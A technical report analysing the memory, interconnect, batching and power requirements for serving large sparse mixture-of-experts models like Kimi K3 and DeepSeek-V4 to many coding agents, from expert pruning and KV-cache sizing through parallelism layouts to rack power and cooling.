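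The choice of sample text also matters. In the same paper, some models pruned using general web text instead of code scored zero on coding tests. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) examined the opposite case in a model with 512 experts per layer. The quarter of its experts that mattered least for coding handled 24.9 percent of the routing decisions on visual puzzles, about what a random quarter would. The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks used different measures of importance, but it suggests that experts that matter little for one task may handle a typical share of the work on another.

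Merging experts often damages a model more than deleting some of them. Suppose a router mixes 70 percent of expert A with 30 percent of expert B for one token, and 10 percent with 90 percent for another. A merged expert has to use the same blend for both tokens. Lasby and colleagues show that the resulting error grows with the difference between the two experts and with how much the router varies the mix.

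In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested pruning with REAP and merging with a newer method, REAM, on everyday tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. With a quarter of the experts removed from Qwen3-30B, a 61 GB model, the two methods scored within a point of each other on standard benchmarks. On Hostinger's writing tasks, however, the pruned model kept 93.6 percent of its original quality and the merged one 62.5 percent. With half the experts removed, the figures were 70.3 and 51.8 percent. Benchmarks can therefore make a compressed model look much better than it is in use. Most of the significant losses on email templates came from broken formats and runaway answers.

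*GEAR²* (2026) recovers some of the loss by using the remaining experts to make up for the missing ones. In three models with half their experts removed, it scored 1.8 to 3.6 points higher than a simpler method that fills the gap with an average.

Pruning experts reduces memory almost in proportion to the number removed. It doesn't speed up a single session, as *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out, because each token still uses the same number of experts. Large batches do run faster, since there are fewer experts to read from memory.

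Users have published pruned versions of Kimi K3. Removing half its experts would leave about 840 GB of weights, which fit on four 288 GB chips instead of eight. One such version, runrunway's *Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts*, comes with a warning that nobody has validated its quality. An earlier version, *Kimi K3 REAP 224experts*, keeps only a quarter of the experts. By the same calculation, its weights would fit on eight H100s, but according to its model card, languages other than English are broken. In *Kimi-K3-REAP55-GGUF*, prometheusAIR combines pruning with a format of about 2 bits per weight, which reduces the model to 343 GB, small enough for two 288 GB chips.

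The results for Kimi K2 suggest that a half-size Kimi K3 could still write code well, but they are less encouraging for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

### Why sparse models need large batches

An MI355X can perform up to 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, according to AMD, and read 8 TB from memory each second. In the time it takes to read one weight, it can do enough arithmetic to use that weight for about 335 tokens, so a batch of 335 would keep the chip busy with a dense model. In Kimi K3, an expert receives on average only one token in 56, so the batch would need to be 56 times as large, or nearly 19,000 tokens. The batch size actually needed is lower, though still in the thousands, because Kimi K3 multiplies its 4-bit weights by 8-bit values, which current chips do more slowly.

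The smallest set-up that can run a mixture-of-experts model is therefore about as large as for a dense model with the same number of parameters, and a production set-up has to handle far more sessions. AMD's example eight-chip set-up for Kimi K3 allows at most 64 sessions at once. At that limit, if tokens were routed evenly among the experts, each expert in use would process fewer than two tokens per pass.

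## Memory needed for each running agent

The KV caches of all sessions on a replica must fit in the memory not used by the weights, which limits how many agents the replica can serve.

### What the cache stores

In the attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the new token's query, then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighted by their scores. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows, and the software can calculate them once and store them in the KV cache. It doesn't store old queries because no later step uses them.

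Each layer does this many times in parallel, in its separate heads, and every layer needs its own keys and values. In a standard model, the size of the cache is therefore

cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and KV heads are the heads that have keys and values of their own. For example, a model with 61 layers (as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 8 KV heads of size 128 in BF16 needs

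2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 249,856 bytes per token.

At one million tokens, this comes to about 250 GB for a single session, nearly all the memory of a 288 GB chip.

Everything the model reads or writes adds to the cache, including files, tool results and its own reasoning, so agents build up large caches. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the median call to the model, about 119,000 tokens were already in the cache, and the model read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. One in ten Claude Code calls had more than 467,000 tokens in the cache. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found much smaller sessions on a common coding benchmark, where they reached 16,000 to 40,000 tokens.

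When a session approaches the model's limit, the agent software can shrink the cache by replacing the session's history with a summary. This happened in fewer than one in ten of the developers' sessions.

### Making the cache smaller

Developers can shrink each cache entry, store fewer entries than there are tokens, or keep a cache in fewer layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) points out that these savings multiply.

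A large model may have 128 query heads. If each had its own keys and values, the cache would take up 4 TB at one million tokens. The standard example already assumes that 16 query heads share each key-value (KV) head, which reduces the cache to 250 GB.

Latent attention shrinks the cache further by storing one short list of numbers per token, called a latent, from which all the heads derive their keys and values. In Kimi K3, this list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry the token's position. The standard example stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, so storing 576 instead would cut its cache to 70 GB.

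Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep such a list. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head has a fixed-size table instead of a growing cache. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a smaller model that uses the same method, explains how the table works. For each new token, the layer looks up the table's current value for the token's key, compares it with the token's actual value and writes the difference into the table. Older information fades at a rate that can differ from row to row. A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a million tokens, so the model keeps the 24 latent layers to look up exact passages.

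Kimi K3's growing cache therefore needs

24 layers × 576 numbers × 1 byte = 13,824 bytes per token.

The fixed tables add about 0.45 GB per session, whatever its length. AMD's size column lists 2 bytes per value for the latent cache, but its total of 14.5 GB for 1,048,576 tokens is correct only at 1 byte per value, which matches the FP8 format in AMD's text.

DeepSeek-V4 saves memory by merging neighboring tokens in its cache. About half of its layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, and the rest store one for every 128. All layers also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at one million tokens, the Pro model's cache is 10 percent the size of its predecessor V3.2's and about 2 percent the size of a standard cache with 8 KV heads of size 128 in BF16. In the 61-layer example, 2 percent would be 5 GB.

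DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, saves memory in two more ways. Several layers share one cache, and most of the cache uses a 4-bit format. This reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. That figure excludes the recent tokens that each layer keeps separately, whose memory use doesn't grow with the context. DeepSeek's own tests found only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit cache. The model is in commercial use. According to DeepSeek (2026), it replaced V4-Flash immediately and took over requests for V4-Pro on September 14.

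| Design | Cache per token | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 layers, 128 KV heads, BF16 | 4 MB | 400 GB | 4 TB |
| 61 layers, 8 KV heads, BF16 | 250 KB | 25 GB | 250 GB |
| 61 layers, latent, BF16 | 70 KB | 7 GB | 70 GB |
| Kimi K3 (plus 0.45 GB of fixed tables) | 13.8 KB | 1.4 GB | 13.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 0.5 GB | 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.09 GB | 0.9 GB |

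### How many sessions fit on one node

In AMD's layout for eight MI355X chips, each chip has about 104 GB free after loading its share of Kimi K3's weights. Subtracting the weights from the chip's listed capacity gives only 83 GB, but AMD lists capacity in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger than decimal ones, so each chip holds 309 decimal GB. Working space for processing prompts takes nearly 1 GB of the free memory.

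A session of one million tokens needs 13.8 GB on every chip, plus 0.06 GB for the chip's share of the fixed tables. The node can hold at most seven such sessions, or about 70 sessions of 100,000 tokens each.

The real limits are lower because the serving software also needs memory. AMD's launch command lets the software use only 93 percent of each chip's memory, which reduces the limits to five long sessions or about 55 shorter ones. Communication buffers and other working space reduce them further. AMD's example, with 64 sessions of up to 16,384 tokens, would need only about 18 GB per chip.

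The limit for long sessions is so low because the node stores every latent cache eight times. Tensor parallelism gives each chip some of the attention heads. This divides the fixed tables among the chips, since each head has its own. But all heads read the same latents, so every chip needs a complete copy of them. If each chip instead kept the latents for an eighth of the tokens, the same node could hold more than 50 sessions of one million tokens. vLLM's developers have a prototype that divides the cache this way. In early experiments, it raised output by 40 percent over ordinary tensor parallelism on selected workloads.

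A full node also answers more slowly. With 70 sessions of 100,000 tokens each and evenly distributed routing, every chip would have to read about 145 GB of weights and 100 GB of cache in each pass. At 8 TB per second, that takes about 31 milliseconds, which limits each session to 33 tokens a second without a draft model. This would still be close to the speed of commercial services. In the developers' sessions, the median speed was 47 tokens a second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token.

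### Sharing the beginning of a context

Sessions that begin with the same text can share the cache for that text. Each key and value depends on all the tokens before it, so sharing ends at the first difference, and even a small change near the top makes the rest of the stored cache useless. *Leyline* (2026) cites a blog post reporting that vLLM lost 90 percent of its throughput on agent sessions because a header varied from request to request.

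Agents doing similar work often start from the same instructions, tool descriptions and program code. Suppose sessions of 100,000 tokens on the Kimi K3 node share their first 50,000 tokens. Each chip then has to hold the latents for those tokens only once, so about 137 sessions fit instead of 70.

This reuse, called prefix caching, also saves work within a session. An agent resends its whole conversation with every call, but each prompt begins with the text of the previous one, so the software only has to process what is new. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, prefill for a turn with 21,600 tokens of context took about 0.15 seconds with the cache and about 2 seconds without it. The difference grows with the length of the session.

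Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7 percent of all prompt tokens came from the cache. The share was lower, at 73 to 86 percent, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. That range is calculated from figures that Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *KITE*, collected for six models in August and September 2026. OpenRouter's data do not distinguish agents from other users, so ordinary chats may explain part of the gap.

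Kimi K3's fixed tables make this reuse harder. A latent cache for 100,000 tokens also contains the cache for the first 50,000, but a fixed table holds only its latest state, which every new token overwrites. vLLM therefore saves snapshots of the tables at the end of each prompt and, optionally, at regular intervals such as every 32,000 tokens. When a second request begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM also saves a snapshot at the end of the shared part so that a third request can reuse it. Each snapshot uses 0.45 GB, as much as the latents for over 30,000 tokens, so saving one after every token would quickly fill the memory.

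### Moving paused sessions out of accelerator memory

While an agent waits for a tool or a person, its cache sits unused but still takes up memory. Running and idle sessions usually share the same accelerator memory, and when running sessions need room, the software deletes the caches that have gone unused the longest. An agent whose cache was deleted can still continue, but the model first has to process its whole context again.

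In the developers' sessions, 92 percent of the time went to waiting for a person and only 3 percent to generating text. Some sessions stayed open for days, which inflates the first figure. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at one hour, the share of time spent generating text rose to 14.5 percent. An agent that works without supervision would be busier. Between a developer's request and the final answer, the model was generating text for 41 percent of the time, and tools were running for about 60 percent.

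Moving a cache elsewhere is worthwhile only if the wait is long enough. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, but the 4 percent of calls that lasted over a minute made up 85 percent of all tool time. An unsupervised agent with the same pattern of tool calls could have its cache elsewhere for about half the time (85 percent of the 60 percent of its time spent on tool calls), so a node could serve about twice as many agents as it can hold at once.

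Software cannot easily predict when an agent will need its cache again. *CacheWise* (2026) found that the time between a coding agent's calls varied widely, though the length of tool calls was not entirely arbitrary. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) studied two coding agents that a large cloud provider runs for up to 27,000 active sessions at once. In one of them, sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) accounted for up to 86.5 percent of the calls to the model. Some sub-agents returned to their context later, while others made a single call and never needed it again. A single agent can therefore need several caches, some of them only briefly.

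Commercial services handle the uncertainty by limiting how long they keep a cache. *Leyline* reports that Anthropic's limit is five minutes by default, with an option of one hour. In the developers' sessions, the median wait for a person to respond was 1.4 minutes, but one in ten waits lasted more than 20 minutes. Because of such gaps, cache misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did.

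Ordinary server memory and disks have room to keep caches for longer. A paused Kimi K3 session with 100,000 tokens takes about 1.8 GB there, because storage needs only one copy of the latents. One terabyte would hold about 550 such sessions, and a disk that reads 10 GB per second could load one in about a fifth of a second. vLLM can also check an external store for a cache, and it uses whichever stored version matches more of the prompt.

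DeepSeek keeps the cache for shared prefixes on disk. In DeepSeek-V4, saving the uncompressed cache entries for every token would take about eight times as much disk space as saving the compressed ones. Operators can instead save only some of the uncompressed entries and recalculate the rest. V4.1-Flash saves none of them and rebuilds them approximately from a short stretch of recent text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this has a negligible effect on quality. Together with the model's other savings, this method reduces the stored cache to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

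An operator can also delete the cache and keep only the text. Three bytes can identify any token in Kimi K3's vocabulary, so a context of 100,000 tokens fits in 300 KB, about 1/6,000 the size of its cache. Any replica of the model can rebuild the cache from the text with one long prefill.

### One more agent or one more replica

A second replica of Kimi K3 needs another 1.56 TB for weights and, on this hardware, another eight chips. One more agent with 100,000 tokens needs 1.4 GB on each of the existing chips, or 11.5 GB in total, which is 0.7 percent of the memory that the weights occupy in AMD's layout. An agent with one million tokens needs 111 GB in total, or about 7 percent.

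These percentages understate the difference in cost, because hardware is added in whole nodes of eight chips. The first agent needs a full node. The next 69 need no new hardware, though each slows the others down a little. The 71st needs a second node, unless one of the others can pause.

On older chips, the weights leave less room for agents. On the cluster of 32 H100s described earlier, about 19 GB per card remained after loading Kimi K3. If the software copies the latent cache to every card, the cluster can hold one session of one million tokens or about a dozen of 100,000. The cluster rents for $64 an hour whether it runs one agent or a dozen, so a dozen agents cost about $5 an hour each.

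Smaller caches reduce the memory each agent needs relative to a replica of the model. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cache for a session of one million tokens takes up 0.9 GB. The model's 552 billion main parameters would take up 276 GB even at half a byte each, about 300 times as much. With caches this small, the speed of the chips would probably limit the number of agents before memory did.

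## Why the chips must be closely connected

Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one chip, so at least eight chips have to work together on every token and exchange results as they go. The way the operator divides the model among the chips determines how often they exchange results and how much data they send.

### Three ways to divide a model

With tensor parallelism, the method behind most of the chip counts so far, each chip multiplies the token's values by its own slice of every large matrix and gets a partial result. The chips have to add these results together, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next step can start. In a simple layout, according to vLLM's developers, Kimi K3 needs two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the experts. With 93 layers, that makes 186 for every token.

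Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. With 64 chips, each would hold 14 of Kimi K3's 896 experts in every layer. Once the router has picked 16 experts for a token, the software sends the token's values to the chips that hold those experts, and those chips send their outputs back. Magro, Martin and colleagues at AMD (2026) explain in *KOSMOS* that the amount of traffic and its destinations change with every pass, and that chips with popular experts receive the most. Expert parallelism does not cover the attention weights, so each chip often keeps a full copy of them and handles its own sessions. The attention step then needs no exchange between chips.

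Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips, called a stage, a run of consecutive layers. Each stage passes its result to the next once per token. In most models this result is a single list of values, which would be 14 KB at Kimi K3's width. Kimi K3 has to pass on more because its layers can also use the results of much earlier layers, a feature called Attention Residuals. It keeps one summary for every 12 layers, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts at most nine lists that any layer can use, so a stage can pass on as much as 129 KB per token. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot used careful caching to keep the feature's overhead in pipeline training to 4 percent.

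A pipeline's one large drawback is that a second stage adds memory but doesn't make a single session faster. Each token goes through the stages in order, so while one stage works on a session's token, the others can only work on other sessions.

| Method | What each chip holds | Exchanges per token | Data per token for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | A slice of every large matrix | 186 all-reduces | 37 MB in total |
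| Expert parallelism | Whole experts | 92 trips out and 92 back | Up to 16 MB in total |
| Pipeline parallelism | All or part of some layers | One hand-over between stages | 14 to 129 KB per hand-over |

The figure for expert parallelism assumes that each value takes one byte when sent to the experts and two bytes when returned, as in DeepSeek-V4. The figure would be twice as high if Kimi K3 didn't shorten each token's list of values before sending it to the experts.

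### How far apart the chips can be

Tensor parallelism is the hardest of these methods to stretch over a distance. An all-reduce among eight chips usually takes two steps. First, each chip cuts its partial result into eight pieces, keeps one and sends each of the others to the chip responsible for adding up that piece. Then each chip sends its finished piece to the other seven. A partial result for one token has 7,168 values of two bytes, or 14,336 bytes, so each chip sends

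2 × 7/8 × 14,336 = 25,088 bytes per all-reduce.

Over 186 all-reduces, this comes to 4.7 MB per chip, sent in 372 steps that have to follow one another.

The table compares three kinds of link. The data-center row uses the speed of the network on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which had eight 400-gigabit connections per eight-GPU node, according to InfoQ (2025). The internet row uses a 1-gigabit line. The delays per step are assumed round numbers.

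| Link | Speed per chip, each way | Assumed delay per step | Time to send 4.7 MB | Delay over 372 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 2 microseconds | 0.005 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Data-center network | 50 GB/s | 10 microseconds | 0.09 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Internet | 0.125 GB/s | 10 ms | 37 ms | 3,720 ms |

vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens a second, or 9 ms per token, for a single user on eight GPUs joined by NVLink. If the same chips were connected only by the data-center network, they might still produce about 80 tokens a second. Connected only over the internet, they would produce one token roughly every four seconds.

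Nearly all of the time on the internet link is delay, so more bandwidth would barely help. For the exchanges to take no more than 9 ms per token, each step would have to finish within 24 microseconds, and light travels only about 5 km through optical fiber in that time. In principle, chips that share every layer could therefore be in different buildings on one campus, but not in different cities. Sending whole partial results to every chip would halve the number of steps and so double the maximum distance between chips, but it would require sending four times as much data.

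Bandwidth becomes more important when the chips process many tokens at once, because the amount of data grows with the number of tokens while the number of steps stays the same. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each chip must send 47 GB. That takes about 0.05 seconds over NVLink, 0.9 seconds over the data-center network and more than six minutes over the internet line.

A pipeline works much better over long distances. Even a 129 KB hand-over would take only about 11 ms on the same internet line, so attempts to run large models on scattered machines usually use pipelines.

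NVIDIA's listed layouts for Kimi K3 follow the same logic inside the data center. The layout for 32 H200s, which fill four servers, uses eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, so the frequent exchanges stay inside a server and only the hand-overs between stages cross the network. The layout for 16 GB200s, in a rack with NVLink throughout, uses tensor parallelism across all 16.

Even over NVLink, the exchanges slow the model down. vLLM's developers reorganized the last step of each expert layer, which includes an all-reduce, and cut its delay by about 20 percent. This made the whole model 7 to 8 percent faster, so that step must have taken about a third of the running time. Adding chips also helps a single user very little. Going from 8 to 16 GPUs raised the speed from 111 to 118 tokens a second, although each chip had about half as many weights to read.

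### Racks, pods and supernodes

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by links fast enough for them to work as one machine. For years, a domain was usually a single server. According to NVIDIA, the largest NVLink domain before the GB200 NVL72 rack had eight GPUs, each with 900 GB/s of link bandwidth. The rack connects 72 GPUs with 1.8 TB/s each.

The table gives the makers' figures for link speed, adding both directions together. The memory column is the combined HBM of all the chips.

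| System | Chips | Combined memory | Link speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 server | 8 | 1.1 TB | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | about 13.5 TB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3.6 TB/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | about 0.8 TB/s |
| Google TPU pod (Ironwood) | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 1.2 TB/s |

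NVIDIA says that NVLink, which connects the GPUs in its 72-GPU rack, is 36 times as fast as 400-gigabit Ethernet. NVIDIA counts traffic in both directions for NVLink but in only one direction for Ethernet. Counted the same way, NVLink is 18 times as fast.

Domains differ in the pattern of their links, as well as in the number of chips and the speed per chip. In AMD's eight-GPU servers, each chip has a direct link to each of the other seven. Magro and colleagues put the total link speed at 1,008 GB/s per chip, but any two chips can exchange data at only a seventh of that. Nvidia's racks have switches, so a GPU can use its full link speed to reach any other in the rack. In a TPU pod, each chip has direct links only to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, so messages to distant chips pass through others.

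Huawei's system, which it calls a supernode, has 384 chips in 12 cabinets and network switches in four more. Optical links connect them all, so a scale-up domain doesn't have to fit into one rack. All of the systems in the table except the H200 server have enough memory for several replicas of Kimi K3. The reason to spread one replica over dozens of chips is to serve more sessions per chip.

### What wider domains gain

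NVIDIA measured this gain with DeepSeek-R1, an older model with 256 experts per layer. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism on NVL72 Rack Scale* reports that each GPU produced up to 1.8 times as much output when the experts were spread over 32 GPUs instead of 8. According to the post's AI-generated summary, each user received 100 tokens a second in this comparison. In a separate simulation, NVIDIA found a sixfold gain at medium speeds from combining wide expert parallelism with separate hardware for prefill and decode. Both results come from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.

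The gain comes from dividing the experts among more GPUs. Each GPU has to hold and read 32 of DeepSeek-R1's experts per layer when there are 8 GPUs, but only 8 when there are 32. Each expert serves the sessions on all the GPUs, so it processes more tokens each time a GPU reads its weights. Holding fewer experts also leaves each GPU more memory for caches, which allows larger batches.

A calculation for Kimi K3 shows how much memory is involved. Suppose an operator has 64 chips with 288 GB of memory each and wants to run sessions of 100,000 tokens. The calculated figures are upper limits because they don't set aside any memory for working space.

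| Arrangement of 64 chips | Weights per chip | Most sessions in total | Tokens per expert per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 replicas, latent cache copied to every chip | 205 GB | about 460 | 1 |
| 8 replicas, latent cache divided among the chips | 205 GB | about 2,900 | 6 |
| 1 replica, experts spread over all chips | 137 GB | about 5,300 | 94 |

The single large replica holds more than 11 times as many sessions as eight replicas that copy their latent caches. Most of this advantage comes from avoiding duplicate caches, which an operator can also do without a wider domain. vLLM's deployment guide now includes tested layouts that divide the cache among eight chips, and the large replica holds about 1.8 times as many sessions as these layouts do. It also lets each expert handle many more tokens per pass, which a model as sparse as Kimi K3 needs to make good use of the chips' computing power.

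NVIDIA acknowledges that smaller models with fewer experts gain less, because the extra communication can outweigh the savings. vLLM's developers describe a similar trade-off for Kimi K3: tensor parallelism gives each user fast answers but limits total output, while with large-scale expert parallelism the network can slow each user's answers.

### When computing can hide communication

NVIDIA's post claims that large-scale expert parallelism would be impractical without the rack's 130 TB/s of total bandwidth. DeepSeek is less convinced that more bandwidth is always needed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication in the model's expert layers takes less time than the calculations, so software can do both at once and hide the communication time behind the calculations. The software splits the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips calculate one wave, they receive the tokens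 for the next and send back the results of the previous one.

The report derives how much bandwidth this takes. Let h be the length of the list that goes to an expert and d the expert's inner size. An expert consists of three matrices of h by d numbers, and each number takes two operations, so processing one token in one expert takes 6hd operations. The token's list travels to the expert at one byte per value and comes back at two, so the links carry 3h bytes. Dividing the two gives

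6hd / 3h = 2d operations per byte.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts have an inner size of 3,072, so the ratio is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip's links can keep up if it performs at most 6,144 operations for every byte they can carry, or about 6.1 trillion operations a second for each GB/s of bandwidth.

Shortening the list doesn't change the ratio, because the list's length cancels out. Kimi K3's experts also have an inner size of 3,072, so the same threshold applies to them if the number formats are the same.

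At 900 GB/s in each direction, NVLink could keep up with a chip doing 5.5 quadrillion operations a second. A 400-gigabit network connection could keep up with 0.3 quadrillion, about 3 percent of the 4-bit peak that AMD lists for the MI355X. These figures don't settle whether decode needs NVLink, because chips spend most of their time reading memory during decode and run far below their peak.

In the single large replica of Kimi K3 described above, each chip would serve about 82 sessions. A chip that reads 8 TB per second would need about 36 ms per pass to read its weights and caches. In the same pass, it would have to send 1.3 GB to other chips, which takes 1.4 ms over NVLink and 26 ms over the network. If the sending overlapped perfectly with the reading, neither connection would slow the pass. But with sessions of 10,000 tokens, each chip could hold 256 sessions, and sending their data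 over the network would take 81 ms. Reading would still take 36 ms, so the network would more than double the time per pass.

An ordinary data-center network could be enough for agents with long contexts, while short chats in large batches benefit from faster NVLink connections. This assumes that data transfers overlap perfectly with computation, which is optimistic. A single session has too little other work to keep the chips busy while they wait for data.

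DeepSeek tested its method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs without this overlap, and latency-sensitive ones up to 1.96 times as fast. The company also dropped an earlier limit on how many nodes a token's experts could be on. Magro and colleagues report comparable gains in training on AMD chips. Their program, which switches between calculating and sending, made models with many experts 1.29 to 1.83 times as fast. But according to vLLM's guide, DeepSeek's program for this, MegaMoE, does not work for Kimi K3 when the nodes communicate over a network instead of NVLink, so operators running that model this way have to use other software for now.

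### Separate pools for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware, so chips that handle both do each less well, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, Umans' account of operating the model. Using a separate pool of chips for each phase also lets the operator divide the model differently in each, for example with wide expert parallelism only for decode.

After prefill, the software sends the session's KV cache to the decode pool. The cache for a 100,000-token Kimi K3 session is about 1.8 GB, which takes about 2 ms to move over NVLink and about 37 ms over a 400-gigabit connection. Because this transfer happens once per request rather than in every layer, the two pools can be further apart than the chips within a pool. AMD's set-up in vLLM's guide puts the pools on separate eight-GPU nodes connected by a network. When both pools are in one NVIDIA rack, the set-up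 in NVIDIA's guide uses NVLink for both this transfer and tensor parallelism.

Choosing the right size for each pool is difficult. If prefill is too slow, the decode chips sit idle, and if it is too fast, processed prompts pile up. NVIDIA's Dynamo software is designed to solve this by moving GPUs between the pools as demand changes.

vLLM's guide lists several set-ups for Kimi K3 on GB300s, which operators of SemiAnalysis' benchmark use to simulate agents at work. Each group in the table holds a full replica.

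| Simultaneous clients | Prefill groups | Decode groups | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 group of 8 | 3 groups of 8 | 32 |
| 24 to 64 | 1 group of 8 | 2 groups of 8 | 24 |
| 240 | 2 groups of 8 | 3 groups of 8 | 40 |
| 240 | 3 groups of 8 | 4 groups of 8 | 56 |
| 336 | 3 groups of 8 | 1 group of 16 | 40 |

With few clients, most of the GPUs work on decode so that each client gets fast answers. The set-up for 336 clients has as many GPUs as one of the set-ups for 240, but most of its GPUs work on prefill, and a single group of 16 with expert parallelism does all the decoding. The guide doesn't give speeds for these set-ups, so it doesn't show which is more efficient.

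### Eight accelerators or 64

None of these set-ups uses 64 chips for one replica, even with hundreds of clients. Kimi K3 therefore does not need the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends, even to serve many agents. The cloud company Northflank also treats the number as advice for production.

Using 64 GPUs is convenient because Kimi K3's 896 experts divide evenly among them. In a 72-GPU rack, this leaves eight GPUs, enough for a separate prefill replica if each has 288 GB of memory.

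The financial case for a large deployment is strong because it can produce many more tokens per GPU. A single user on eight GPUs gets 111 tokens a second, or about 14 per GPU. vLLM's developers reached more than 2,000 tokens a second per GPU in high-throughput tests on GB300s. Much of this difference comes from serving many sessions at once. An operator can also do that on eight chips, but wider domains make the largest batches possible.

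Just getting the model to work physically requires only enough memory for the weights and caches, and short delays between any chips that share a layer. Eight suitable accelerators in one server meet both requirements. Older chips in several servers can also meet them over an ordinary data-center network, as Hyperstack's 32 H100s in four nodes did. Racks with 72 GPUs, groups of 64 and separate pools are used to lower the cost per token.

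## Power and cooling of inference racks

The fast links inside a 72-GPU rack are copper, and a high-speed electrical signal fades within a few meters of copper cable. Optical fiber carries signals much further, but it needs a device at each end to convert between electrical signals and light, which costs money and uses power. Nvidia therefore packs the GPUs close enough together to connect them with copper. It calls the cabling in its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a copper spine. A prototype that joins eight such racks still uses copper between the chips in each rack but fiber between racks, according to the Japanese trade column *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (大原, 2026).

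Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A rack that packs its chips tightly to keep cables short therefore has to remove a lot of heat from a small space.

### Rated power

The smallest current Nvidia machine that can hold Kimi K3 is an eight-GPU B300 server. Nvidia rates its own version, the DGX B300, at 14.5 kW. Each GPU can draw up to 1,100 watts, according to the server maker Supermicro (2026), so the eight together can draw about 8.8 kW. Processors, network cards, fans and losses in the power supplies account for most of the rest. The older DGX B200 needs almost as much power, at 14.3 kW.

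NVIDIA gives about 120 kW for a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, while Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists 125 to 135 kW. HPE puts the newer GB300 rack at 132 to 140 kW. Estimates for Vera Rubin vary more. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the server maker 2CRSi, gives roughly 190 to 230 kW or more, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240 kW.

| System | Accelerators | Rated power | Power per accelerator |
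|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 server | 8 | 14.5 kW | 1.8 kW |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 server | 8 | about 24 kW | 3.0 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 120 to 135 kW | 1.7 to 1.9 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 132 to 140 kW | 1.8 to 1.9 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 190 to 240 kW | 2.6 to 3.3 kW |
| Kyber rack (planned) | 144 | 600 kW | 4.2 kW |

Accelerators of the same generation each use about as much power in a rack as in a small server. The rack is harder to cool because it holds nine times as many accelerators.

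Kyber is the rack Nvidia has announced for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator. Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes a rack with 144 accelerators, each containing four chiplets (smaller chips in one package). A Russian trade report, *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), gives the rack's power consumption as 600 kW and counts 576 accelerators, probably meaning chiplets.

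The design may still change. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reports that SemiAnalysis expects the rack in 2028 instead of 2027 because of problems with a large circuit board inside it. Nvidia responded that its roadmap is intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The Japanese column claims, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia has abandoned the four-chiplet version.

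### What existing data centers are built for

Most data centers have much less power per rack. For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators for the most common rack power at their sites. The average was just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without a few new high-density sites. The most frequent answer was 4 to 5 kW, and only 24 percent of sites had any rack of 30 kW or more.

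Another survey, by the data center association AFCOM, found a much higher average of 27 kW per rack, up from 16 kW a year earlier, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* The gap between the surveys is so large that they may have reached different kinds of sites or measured different things. Even 27 kW is only a fifth of what a GB300 rack needs.

### Why air is not enough

Air can carry away a given amount of heat if enough of it flows past the chips:

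airflow = heat / (1,200 × temperature rise)

Here the heat is in watts, the temperature rise in degrees Celsius and the airflow in cubic meters per second. It takes about 1,200 joules to warm a cubic meter of air by one degree.

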